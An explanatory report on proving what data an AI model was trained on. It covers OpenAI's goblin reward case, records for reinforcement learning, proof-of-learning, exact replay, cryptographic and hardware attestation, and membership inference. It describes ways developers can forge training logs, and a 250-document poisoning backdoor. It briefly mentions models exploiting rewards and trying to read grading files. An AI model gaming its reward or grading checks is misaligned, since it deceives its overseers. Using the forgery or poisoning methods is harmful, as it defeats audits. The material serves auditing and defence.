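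Mentions of the creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had simply picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

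The instructions for Nerdy called for playful language, which partly explained the mentions of goblins and gremlins. But the mentions seemed to be increasing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words. If the researchers had compared outputs from different tasks, the reward might have seemed to favour goblins only because it gave high scores on tasks such as writing fantasy stories.

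The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. The researchers therefore tracked these mentions during training, with and without the instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. They concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model produced more of them. When the company used some of the model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, the model learned the habit again from those, which could strengthen it. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

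OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The evidence that the reward caused the increase in creature mentions is good but circumstantial. OpenAI does not report repeating a training run without the reward, which would have tested this directly. Mentions would rise together under both conditions if the habit had spread from Nerdy, but also if something else in the training encouraged them everywhere. The increase in GPT-5.5 supports the idea that reused outputs played a part, because that model had no Nerdy users who could explain the increase. The company changed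 the reward and the data together, so no one could tell from a later fall in goblin mentions which change had worked.

The investigators relied on several records:

- ChatGPT responses labelled with the user's choice of personality
- outputs from reinforcement learning, grouped by task
- the score that the Nerdy reward gave to each output
- rates of creature words at different points in training, with and without the Nerdy instructions
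- the next model's fine-tuning data, in a form they could search

A perfect custody record for the company's web pages would have been little help, since it would have led investigators to every fantasy story in the corpus. Their search was also easier because they were looking for a conspicuous word. A text search cannot find reused outputs that pass on a habit that doesn't appear in their text. Finding those outputs requires a label on each fine-tuning example that records the run and the instructions that produced it.

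### What a record of reinforcement learning must hold

Reinforcement learning generates training data as it runs, so developers can't hash a finished dataset before training begins. At each step, the model receives a batch of tasks and writes several answers to each. A program or another model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then answers the next batch of tasks. Developers usually discard the answers after each step.

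Sheng, Gu and colleagues tested how much of what a model learns through reinforcement learning can be recovered from the answers it generates during training (*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, 2026). They saved every answer from 1,000 steps of training a small Qwen model. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the answers in their original order, without using the scores or separating right answers from wrong ones. On four tests, the copy's results stayed within an average of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original's throughout training.

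The order of the batches strongly affected the copy's performance. When the researchers presented them in reverse, the copy's score on a mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 steps, then fell back to about 57% as training reached the early answers. A manifest that listed the same files without their order could not be used to distinguish the good model from the poor one. On three tests, repeated training on the last batch alone, 0.1% of the answers, brought the copy within one point of the original. On another test, a smaller model needed the last 50 batches to recover most of its performance.

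Saved outputs can therefore preserve most of what a model learned, but they don't show why those outputs became common. If OpenAI had saved only the answers, it could probably have trained another model to mention goblins without finding the reward that caused the behavior. The record also has to include the scores and the conditions that produced them.

An archive of saved answers and scores does not guarantee that an auditor can repeat the original run. When Sheng and colleagues applied the original reinforcement learning method to the saved data, small differences grew over successive steps. Without corrections, the copy's mathematics score fell almost to zero by step 100.

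The goblin case suggests what a custody record for reinforcement learning should contain.

| Part of the record | What to keep | What it would show about the goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The full prompt, any personality instructions, the version and the source dataset | Whether they appeared only under Nerdy |
| Model | The checkpoint and training step that produced each output | When the habit began to grow |
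| Output | The complete text and any use of tools, including low-scoring attempts, in order | Which answers contained them |
| Reward | Each separate score, with the version of the program or model that gave it | Which reward favoured them |
| Reuse | Every later dataset that includes the output | Which later models trained on them |

Separate scores are necessary because a total can hide a bad component. If the company had logged only the total, a small preference for goblins could have gone unnoticed among the scores for accuracy and helpfulness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends logging the components as well as the versions of the reward code and of the parser, the program that extracts the answer from the model's text. A developer who later fixes a fault in either program can then rescore the saved outputs without repeating the run. The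 guide also warns that a reward cannot reveal when a model is exploiting it, because cheating raises the score.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how the model's developers used session records to look for cheating during training. Every one to three days, they checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 task environments for signs such as attempts to read the files used for grading. For the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the model's work from its edit history and examined what it did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it, so a company that kept only summaries could not have used this method.

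The links to later datasets fit the W3C's provenance notation. We could write a simplified version of the goblin loop as:

```
used(run_1, nerdy_reward)
wasGeneratedBy(outputs, run_1)
wasDerivedFrom(examples, outputs)
used(run_2, examples)
wasGeneratedBy(new_model, run_2)
```

An investigator can trace the new model back to the reward. A company that discovers a faulty reward can list every model that may have picked up the fault, including any still in training.

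The "used" lines are essential here, although they can mislead in the record of a web crawl. The reward contributed no text to the fine-tuning examples, so someone who followed only the derivation line would trace the examples back to the outputs and miss the reward. They would also miss a teacher that supplies only probabilities.

Storage is a fairly small obstacle. The run that Sheng and colleagues saved had 4,096 answers at each of 1,000 steps, or about 4.1 million in total. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, at 4 bytes per token, they would take up about 16 gigabytes. The same number of agent sessions of 100,000 tokens each would take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk, though a large company has many such runs.

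For runs that produce too much to keep, *What Broke & Why* suggests saving only a sample of the training outputs. A 1% sample would easily have shown the goblins, but it would be much less reliable for rare behaviour. A dangerous behaviour that occurred once in every 100,000 answers would appear about 41 times in a run of 4.1 million, and a random 1% sample would miss every instance about two times in three. The company should still keep every output it reuses, since a later model will train on those.

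## Proving that a model was trained on the recorded data

Suppose the company gives the linguist a manifest that lists the glossary, along with a log showing that the model trained on it three times. She still has to trust the company that the log describes the model she tested. If the company also trained on a phrasebook and left it out of the manifest, the translation skill may have come from the phrasebook, and she couldn't find that out from the listed files.

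The claim "we trained this model on these data" rests on five premises.

| Premise | Evidence for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The manifest lists the data | A hash for each document, which an auditor can recompute | The company hashed the raw pages but trained on rewritten text |
| The company fixed the manifest before training | A dated copy of the manifest's hash that someone else holds | The company wrote the manifest after a complaint, or prepared several and showed one |
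| The run used all the listed data, as stated | Replays of training steps, or tests for signs of the listed text | The run stopped early or skipped a source |
| The run used nothing else | A replay of every step, or hardware that records everything the program reads | Someone added a few documents at a step that nobody checked |
| The released model is the run's output | A match between the released weights and the hash of the last checkpoint | The company trained the model further, or serves a different one |

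The manifest and its date are the easiest to establish. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system in which the maker of each dataset, program or model hashes it and signs a manifest. The maker can also post the manifest to a distributed ledger, a shared record that is very hard to change unnoticed. Before training, the developer checks the data and software against their manifests. This protects an honest developer from tampering by others, but a dishonest developer could still check one dataset and train on another.

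The company can send the manifest's hash to an outsider before the run starts, to prove that the manifest existed by then without revealing the data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces data during the run, so the company would have to record each batch as the model produces it.

Outsiders can hash the weights of an open-weight model but not those of a closed one. Companies often compress the weights before serving a model, which changes the hash, so the record has to cover the compression too.

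### Why the weights cannot settle the matter

An auditor needs the log because the finished weights aren't enough to work out exactly what data the company used. For example, if the company had five identical copies of a glossary, the auditor couldn't tell from the weights which one it trained the model on.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that different data can also lead to the same weights. At each step of training, the program takes a batch of documents and calculates a gradient for each one, which describes how to change every weight to predict that document better. It then averages the gradients:

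```
new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient
```

Each training step updates the weights using only the average gradient of the documents in a batch. Two documents with gradients of 2 and 6 for some weight therefore change it by the same amount as two others with gradients of 3 and 5, since both pairs average 4. A real model has billions of weights, so a batch that matches on all of them is hard to find, but a forger can draw many random batches and keep the one whose update is closest to the original.

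A company that wanted to deny using the glossary could replace each batch in its log that contained the glossary with one that did not, without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

The paper is about unlearning, in which a developer removes someone's data from a trained model on request. It concludes that nobody can prove the removal by comparing weights, and that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed. For the same reason, evidence about which data a company used has to come from the training run. Membership inference, which tests a finished model's behaviour for traces of a text, can at most supplement this evidence.

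Forging works only if the auditor accepts small differences between the logged and recomputed updates and the forger can choose the batches. Later methods restrict the accepted differences, the choice of batches, or both.

### Proof-of-learning

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 to let developers support a claim to own a model by showing that they had trained it. The developer keeps a log of checkpoints, the data used at each step, and the training settings. A verifier picks two checkpoints from the log, repeats the training from the earlier one, and measures how far the result is from the later one. Different hardware gives slightly different results, so the verifier accepts any distance below a threshold.

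Other researchers soon found ways to cheat. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe several:

- **Starting close to the end:** The developer picks "random" starting weights that are already near the finished model, so a short fake run can reach it.
- **Making data to order:** The developer adds noise to examples so that their gradients push the weights in the desired direction.
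- **Gluing:** The developer reports the beginning of one run and the end of another, which hides the data from the second run's early steps.
- **Interpolation:** The developer fills the gap between two glued runs with invented checkpoints, so that the weights never seem to jump.

A verifier can catch gluing by retraining the stretch where the two runs meet. But retraining takes a lot of compute, and a verifier who can check only a few stretches may miss that one.

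### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud took on a harder problem. Proof-of-learning had to withstand only cheats who spend less on computing than honest training would cost. A company hiding its data might happily spend more. Their protocol has five steps:

1. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes all those hashes together with a random number. The result is the seed for the run.
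2. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints.
4. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
5. The verifier recomputes the seed, tests whether the checkpoints fit the data in that order, and retrains any suspicious stretches.

For items d₁ to dₙ, a hash function H and a random number r, the seed is:

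```
seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), ..., H(dₙ), r )
```

Correcting one letter of the glossary changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the batches throughout the run. This stops the developer from choosing starting weights close to the finished model's or arranging batches to suit a forgery. The developer can try other values of r, but has no better method than guessing.

To test the checkpoints cheaply, the verifier uses the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. The verifier measures this with the loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts a text badly:

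```
memorisation = average loss on unused text − loss on this text
```

Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. For each stretch of data, memorisation peaked at the next checkpoint and then slowly faded. Invented checkpoints had no such peak. In a glued run, the model showed no memorisation of data from before the join. Running these tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training, not counting any retraining.

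However, the verifier can't test whether a model has memorised text she doesn't know about. When the researchers secretly added code amounting to 5% of the data in one stretch of training, the memorisation test did not detect it. The weights did move unusually far during that stretch, and repeating that stretch of training exposed the addition. But the researchers acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would escape detection, so the protocol can't rule out a planted backdoor. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the seed depends on having the data in advance.

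### OPEN-1B and exact replay

Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data both allow for small differences when a verifier retrains a stretch. These differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

```
(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00
1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01
```

In the first line, the computer adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice and rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 each time. In the second, it adds the two small numbers first, gets 0.008, and rounds 1.008 up to 1.01. Different graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel lanes in different ways. The resulting rounding differences accumulate over training steps, so the discrepancy caused by a forged batch can pass as rounding error.

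Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, removed the need for this tolerance when they trained OPEN-1B. Their software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every supported processor. It also removes smaller differences between chips. For example, it makes other chips treat the very smallest numbers as zero, because Apple's graphics chips do. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position, because the generators on different chips give different numbers from the same seed.

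The order of the data also has to be the same on any machine. Ordinary data loaders change the order when the number of processors changes. For OPEN-1B, the seed and the manifests determine which source supplies the next document, the order of files in each source, and the order of documents in each file. The program joins the documents into one stream and cuts it into windows of 4,097 tokens. The number of processors affects which one loads a given window, but not the windows themselves or their order, so someone with a single computer can rebuild the exact data that 48 processors used at any step.

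The published hash for each step covers the data, the weights, the gradients and the optimiser state, meaning the running averages that the training program uses to size its next changes to the weights. To audit a step, an auditor loads the state before it, repeats each processor's work in turn, combines the results in the original order, and checks that the resulting hash exactly matches the published one. Each step begins with the state in which the previous one ended, so confirming every step shows that the starting weights and the listed data produce the final model.

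One auditor could hardly check the whole run. From the reported speeds, we estimate that a single processor of the kind Gensyn used would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for the whole run. Gensyn therefore invites many people to check a few steps each. It published a checkpoint every 100 steps, dividing the run into about 810 blocks, each of which would take such a processor roughly a day. Volunteers could report false results, but anyone who doubts a result can repeat that block and make an exact comparison, which leaves little room for dispute.

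The model has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens, which took 29.5 days on six machines with eight processors each. In speed tests on this hardware, ordinary training software processed 1,136,000 tokens a second, while the reproducible version processed 217,500, or 169,400 with a hash at every step. At the ordinary speed, the run would have taken about four days. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by doing it on the graphics processors, but training would still be about five times slower than normal. They have not shown that the method works for a much larger model.

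The fixed order also shows which listed documents the run left out. The dataset has about 450 billion tokens, so the model did not train on roughly 11% of it, or some 37 million documents. If the glossary were in this dataset, the linguist could find out whether the model trained on it and at which step, but not whether the model learned anything from it.

The audit covers only what happened after Gensyn took in the data. OPEN-1B uses four public collections that other people had already filtered, and Gensyn added only a few simple filters. An auditor can't learn from the replay which website the glossary came from, or whether an earlier program cut it in half. RepOps is also proprietary, so auditors may have to rely on code they can't inspect.

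### Zero-knowledge proofs

Anyone can audit OPEN-1B because Gensyn published everything, but most companies want to keep their data and weights secret. A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The company first publishes commitments to its data and weights. A commitment, like a hash, ties the company to one exact version of a file without revealing its contents. The company then translates the calculations of each training step into a very large set of equations and produces a proof that the committed data and weights satisfy them. In some systems the auditor can check a proof in under a second, but producing one takes far longer.

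One earlier system took 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with 10.1 million weights, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B had would take about 2.3 years, even for this image model, which is 160 times smaller than OPEN-1B. Reported speeds vary enormously, and *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites another system that needs less than a second per step for 10 million weights. Liang and colleagues still consider the computation needed to prove the full training of a large language model prohibitive.

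Fine-tuning with LoRA is a more realistic target because it trains only a small set of added weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a way to prove every calculation in such a run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that proving each step on 2,048 tokens took 17 to 31 seconds. That paper has long passages about Wi-Fi sensing that have little to do with the method, so we would want someone else to confirm the figures before relying on them.

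Proofs take much less computation if they cover less. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model to an approved dataset without proving every training step, but it is hard to see how such a proof could rule out extra data. Liang and colleagues leave out the training. In their system, the company commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses a test, and the company proves the result. They estimate 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights by adding up timings for separate parts of the calculation. The linguist could use this system to confirm how well a secret model predicts the translations of her 200 sentences, but she would learn nothing about what it was trained on.

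### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor then signs a report containing a hash of the program and of any data the program measured. The signing key stays inside the protected hardware, so the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI company.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *PAL\*M*, using an Intel processor and one NVIDIA graphics processor. Training programs often read records from a disk in random order, and someone could change a record on the disk during the run, so the system measures each record as the program reads it. It combines the record with its position in the dataset, converts the result to a number, and multiplies these numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. The product is the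 same whatever order the records are read in, but it changes if a record is altered.

Training a small GPT-2 model took 401 minutes without these measurements and 425 with them. When the whole dataset fitted into protected memory, the program could hash it once, which added only seconds. Fine-tuning models of roughly 4 to 8 billion weights took at most 2.3% longer with the measurements.

These figures suggest that attested hardware adds far less overhead than exact replay or zero-knowledge proofs, but they compare runs on a machine already in protected mode, so they leave out the overhead of that mode. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that this overhead can be substantial, especially for training on large amounts of data. Chantasantitam and colleagues also leave training across many machines to future work and do not try to defend against physical attacks on the chips. Physical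 attacks matter because a company that wanted to cheat might have the chips in its own building.

Many data centres have older equipment that protects only the main processor. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that running all the training on that processor is often impractical. It proposes running the heavy calculations on ordinary graphics processors and repeating a random sample of them on the protected processor. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar approach to fine-tuning. The provider commits to hashes of the model's state during the run, and the client can later have selected parts recomputed in protected hardware.

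Someone also has to read the code of the program that the hardware attests to, because a developer could paste the phrasebook into the training code, where the dataset's hash would not cover it. The attestation report would still identify the program correctly, but an auditor who didn't read the code would miss the phrasebook.

### Showing that nothing else was used

The company can prove that the glossary was in the run with good evidence about one step, but to prove that the phrasebook was not, it has to account for every step. Even a very small omission can matter. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, making them produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number of documents needed was about the same for all the models, although the largest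 trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

At the average document length in OPEN-1B's dataset, 250 documents contain about 340,000 tokens. That is less than a tenth of the tokens in a typical training step and about 0.00008% of those in the full run, so no accounting of token shares would reveal the documents.

Liu and Sharma try to detect undeclared training data without repeating the whole run. Their system records a fingerprint of the data and weights at every step, links the records in a signed chain, and replays a random 1% of the steps while training continues. This increased training time by at most 19% for a model with 2.02 billion weights on two graphics processors. In their tests, the system almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it to poison a model.

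They spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, though, which makes it easier to catch. If the system replays a share *p* of the steps and the developer tampered with *k* of them, the chance of replaying at least one of those is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

| Steps with undeclared data | Chance of detection, 1% replayed | Chance of detection, 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92% | nearly 100% |
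| 50 | 39% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |

A developer would probably be caught if they spread 250 poisoned documents across 250 steps, but probably not if they put them all into a single step. The planted behaviour might not last in that case, because a model might forget what it learned in one early step, as Qorib and colleagues' models lost the ability to translate. The developer could reduce this risk by choosing a step near the end.

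The random choice of steps also has to stay secret until it is too late to cheat, because anyone who could predict it could tamper with the other steps without being caught. In the fast version of the system, a sealed program on the developer's own machine makes the choice and keeps it secret. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't take the program apart or imitate it.

*OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in heavily optimised training systems. It compares gradients instead, and accepts differences up to a limit based on normal variation between machines. This suits existing equipment better, but an addition to the training data that changes the gradients by less than the limit would pass the check.

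An undeclared influence can also be another model. A company could start from the weights of an older model that had trained on the phrasebook, or train on a teacher model's probabilities. Checking every step by exact replay would expose both, because an auditor without the older weights or the teacher could not reproduce the hashes. Exact replay provides the strongest evidence available that a run used nothing else, and OPEN-1B shows the resources it requires.

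Even then, an attacker could put the 250 documents in the declared data. OPEN-1B's manifests cover 332 million documents, far more than anyone could read, and an audit of every step would confirm that the model trained on the poisoned ones as listed.

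## Inferring training data from a finished model

Courts can accept an item based on its distinctive features instead of a chain of custody, as one did with the whale button. The notes to Rule 901 in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011) give the example of a document that discloses facts known only to one person. If the company refuses to open its records, the linguist could look for something similar in the model, such as a mistake that appears only in the schoolteacher's glossary.

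Few texts leave such obvious evidence, so researchers usually have to rely on a model's tendency to predict a text slightly better after training on it.

### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

Membership inference looks for traces of a text in a model's behaviour. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a choice between the null hypothesis that the company trained the model without the glossary and the alternative that the training data included it. The simplest test measures the model's loss on the glossary and rejects the null hypothesis if the loss is below some threshold.

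A test's true positive rate is the share of training texts that it detects, and its false positive rate is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, because a test can have decent average accuracy without confidently identifying any training text.

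Researchers also report the AUC, which is the chance that a test scores a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Some texts, such as a list of month names, are easy for any model to predict. Stronger tests therefore compare the model's loss on a text with that of a reference model, ideally one that differs only in never having trained on the text.

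### Why researchers doubted the early successes

One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-training texts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers trained a simple word-counting program to separate the two groups. Without using the language model, the program detected 94.7% of the older articles at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best published test. The articles differed in content and style because people had written them years apart. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) traced other apparent successes to similar differences in date and found that most tests barely beat guessing.

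Wang and colleagues built a fairer benchmark from models whose developers had shuffled the training data and published the order. They took a checkpoint from partway through training and compared texts used before it with texts used after it. The word-counting program could no longer separate the groups. The six published tests they tried on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights also failed, with none reaching an AUC significantly above 0.5.

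Zhang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that even a good benchmark measures the false positive rate only for its own models and texts, while the linguist needs the rate for this company's model and this glossary. To measure that directly, she would have to train many copies of the model without the glossary. She could instead compare the glossary with texts that the company definitely did not use, but those texts would have to resemble the glossary in every way that affects the loss.

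Even comparing a published text with its author's unpublished drafts may not show that a model trained on the text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list. A model that never trained on the books would still predict that name better than the rejected names, because many web articles discuss Harry Potter. Likewise, other people may have quoted the glossary in lessons or forum posts.

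### The strongest results

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether better reference models would improve membership inference in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion weights each. Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Repeating training data made detection easier. For one small model, replacing a single pass over the data with two passes over half of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

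In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came closer to the ideal comparison. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair. They then reran a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2, an earlier Olmo model with 1 billion weights, with the chosen documents inserted. Their reference was the Allen Institute's own model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions.

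For new documents inserted once, the test's AUC was 0.767. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected only 3.8% of them, or 8.8% after an adjustment for the noise in each document's score. When each group had its own threshold, the test detected 52% of short, formulaic posts from the question site StackExchange, compared with 5.5% of scientific papers. It detected about 14% of papers inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, although each of these estimates comes from only about 100 pairs. After post-training, 89% of the average effect remained.

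A test with a 1% false positive rate can still produce mostly false accusations if few of the tested documents were in the training data. Suppose an investigator tests 100,000 documents and the company trained on 200 of them. At the 3.8% detection rate, the test finds about 8 of the 200. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,800, or 998 documents. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents were in the training data. If the company had trained on half of the tested documents, 79% of the flags would be right.

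The linguist starts with better odds. Suppose she thinks there is a one in three chance that the glossary was in the training data, roughly the share of cleaned web pages that reached Olmo 3's training mix. A positive result would raise that to about 66%, but she would learn almost nothing from a negative one, which would lower it only from 33.3% to 32.7%.

Testing many documents together works much better. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs are enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false accusation. They would need 87 pairs if they used a weaker reference, the published checkpoint from before the training stage began. If the schoolteacher had written pairs of similar lessons and published one from each pair at random, the linguist might be able to use this method.

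Comparison texts have to come from the same kind of source as the texts being tested. Training on some scientific papers made the model better at predicting other papers, and this effect was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper. In a comparison of 13 unused papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

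Near copies cause a similar problem. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that repetition and paraphrase make it unclear whether a given text counts as part of the training data. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) describe how a company could discredit an auditor in court by showing that the auditor's test also flags samples that resemble the training data but were not in it.

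### Planting a marker in advance

An author can avoid the problem of finding comparison texts by planting a random marker, often called a canary. Suppose the schoolteacher had hidden a random nine-digit number in her page before the crawl. The linguist measures the model's loss on that number and on 999 others that she draws at random from the same range. If the company trained the model without the marker, the real number is no more likely than the others to have the lowest loss, so it comes first only one time in a thousand. More generally, if she accepts any of the top *k* places among *N* numbers:

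```
false positive rate ≤ k / N
```

Zhang and colleagues show that this bound holds whatever else is in the training data, provided the author chooses the marker at random and publishing it doesn't affect the other data. A meaningless number meets the second condition better than a famous fictional character's name.

If other websites copied the number along with the glossary, a positive result would show that the company used one of the copies, without showing which. A negative result would be weak evidence, because a text extraction program may have removed the hidden number or the model may have trained on it too few times. The method also works only if the author adds the number before the crawl.

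A watermark spreads the marker through the text. The author, or a program, slightly favours words from a secret random list, and a model that trains on enough of this text will favour them too. Zhang and colleagues report that this preference is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. One author could hardly supply that much of a pretraining corpus, but might for a small fine-tuning dataset. A glossary is hard to watermark because its author has little freedom to choose the words.

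### Getting the model to reproduce the text

If a model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage from a short prompt, chance is not a plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues consider this sound evidence that the model was trained on the passage, and plaintiffs have used such evidence in lawsuits against AI companies. The passage should be perhaps 50 tokens or longer, and the prompt must not reveal it.

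A model's exact completion of a passage is much weaker evidence that it was trained on that passage when the text is predictable. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of passages that models completed word for word after researchers had removed them from the training data, including a numbered list of American presidents with their dates in office. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers looked for training documents that an OLMo 2 model could continue exactly for 25 tokens, and many of those they found were software licences and other standard text.

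A glossary is a difficult case because alphabetical order and common translations make parts of it predictable. The linguist should therefore look for the schoolteacher's oddities. If the model continued the list with the same three misspellings and the same wrong word for "heron", that would be strong evidence that its training data included the glossary or a copy of it.

The company may have trained the model on the glossary even if the model can't reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well membership inference detected it, so it makes sense to try both methods.

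### Testing whether one model descends from another

The company might have started from another developer's model, in which case the glossary could be in that developer's data. Documentation often omits this information. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face list no parent model.

A model's weights contain much clearer traces of the model it was fine-tuned from than of a single training document. A model has many thousands of internal units, and their order is arbitrary. Two models that start from separate random weights would have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but fine-tuning mostly leaves the units where they were. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether their positions agree.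 Among 210 pairs of models, this test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. A developer could defeat it by shuffling the units, so the paper also presents a second test that withstands shuffling but does not give an exact error rate.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares several features of the weights without downloading the full model. It identified the right parent for all 13 models that had one among the candidates, with no false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir also describe a July 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. People argued about the number for days until someone showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

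Some tests need only a model's output probabilities. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) compared how the probabilities of four answer options changed when they altered the question slightly. They identified the documented parent model in all 22 cases, but had more trouble telling closely related models apart in general.

None of the weight tests can detect distillation, because the student can start from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues count such models as independent. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), identifying the teacher from the student alone is very hard, but feasible with an earlier checkpoint from the student's lineage. An investigator would need the company to have kept and released that checkpoint.

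### What different investigators can reach

All these tests depend on access. In August 2026 Dehghantanha and Homayoun proposed organising the investigation of AI systems around three levels of it.

| Access | What the investigator can collect | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, checkpoints, training data, settings and logs | A detailed account of the likely cause |
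| Grey-box | Prompts, logs, retrieved documents and records of tool use, but no weights or training data | A partial reconstruction of the incident |
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and timing | How the system behaves, with low confidence about why |

In their example of the fraudulent financial assistant, the model's provider has white-box access, the financial firm has grey-box access and an outside regulator has black-box access. They grade confidence in the resulting conclusions as high, medium and low respectively. The provider's "high" grade seems generous, since they also warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce. They have not yet evaluated the framework on a set of real investigations.

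In practice, access rarely fits one level exactly. The linguist could measure losses and run descent tests on an open-weight model without seeing any training data, but she might get only generated text if the model is closed.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears, so that investigators know what to save first:

1. the processor's working memory while it runs the model
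2. the full text given to the model, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents
3. network traffic and tool requests in transit
4. the state of the host computer and the software that runs the model
5. logs of requests and responses
6. the collection of documents that the system searches
7. saved records of an agent's actions and memory
8. weights and checkpoints
9. training data and the records of how the developer used them

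The evidence at the bottom of the ranking lasts longest, but outsiders can rarely access it. The ranking applies better to a stored web corpus than to reinforcement learning, because developers usually discard the outputs that reinforcement learning produces.

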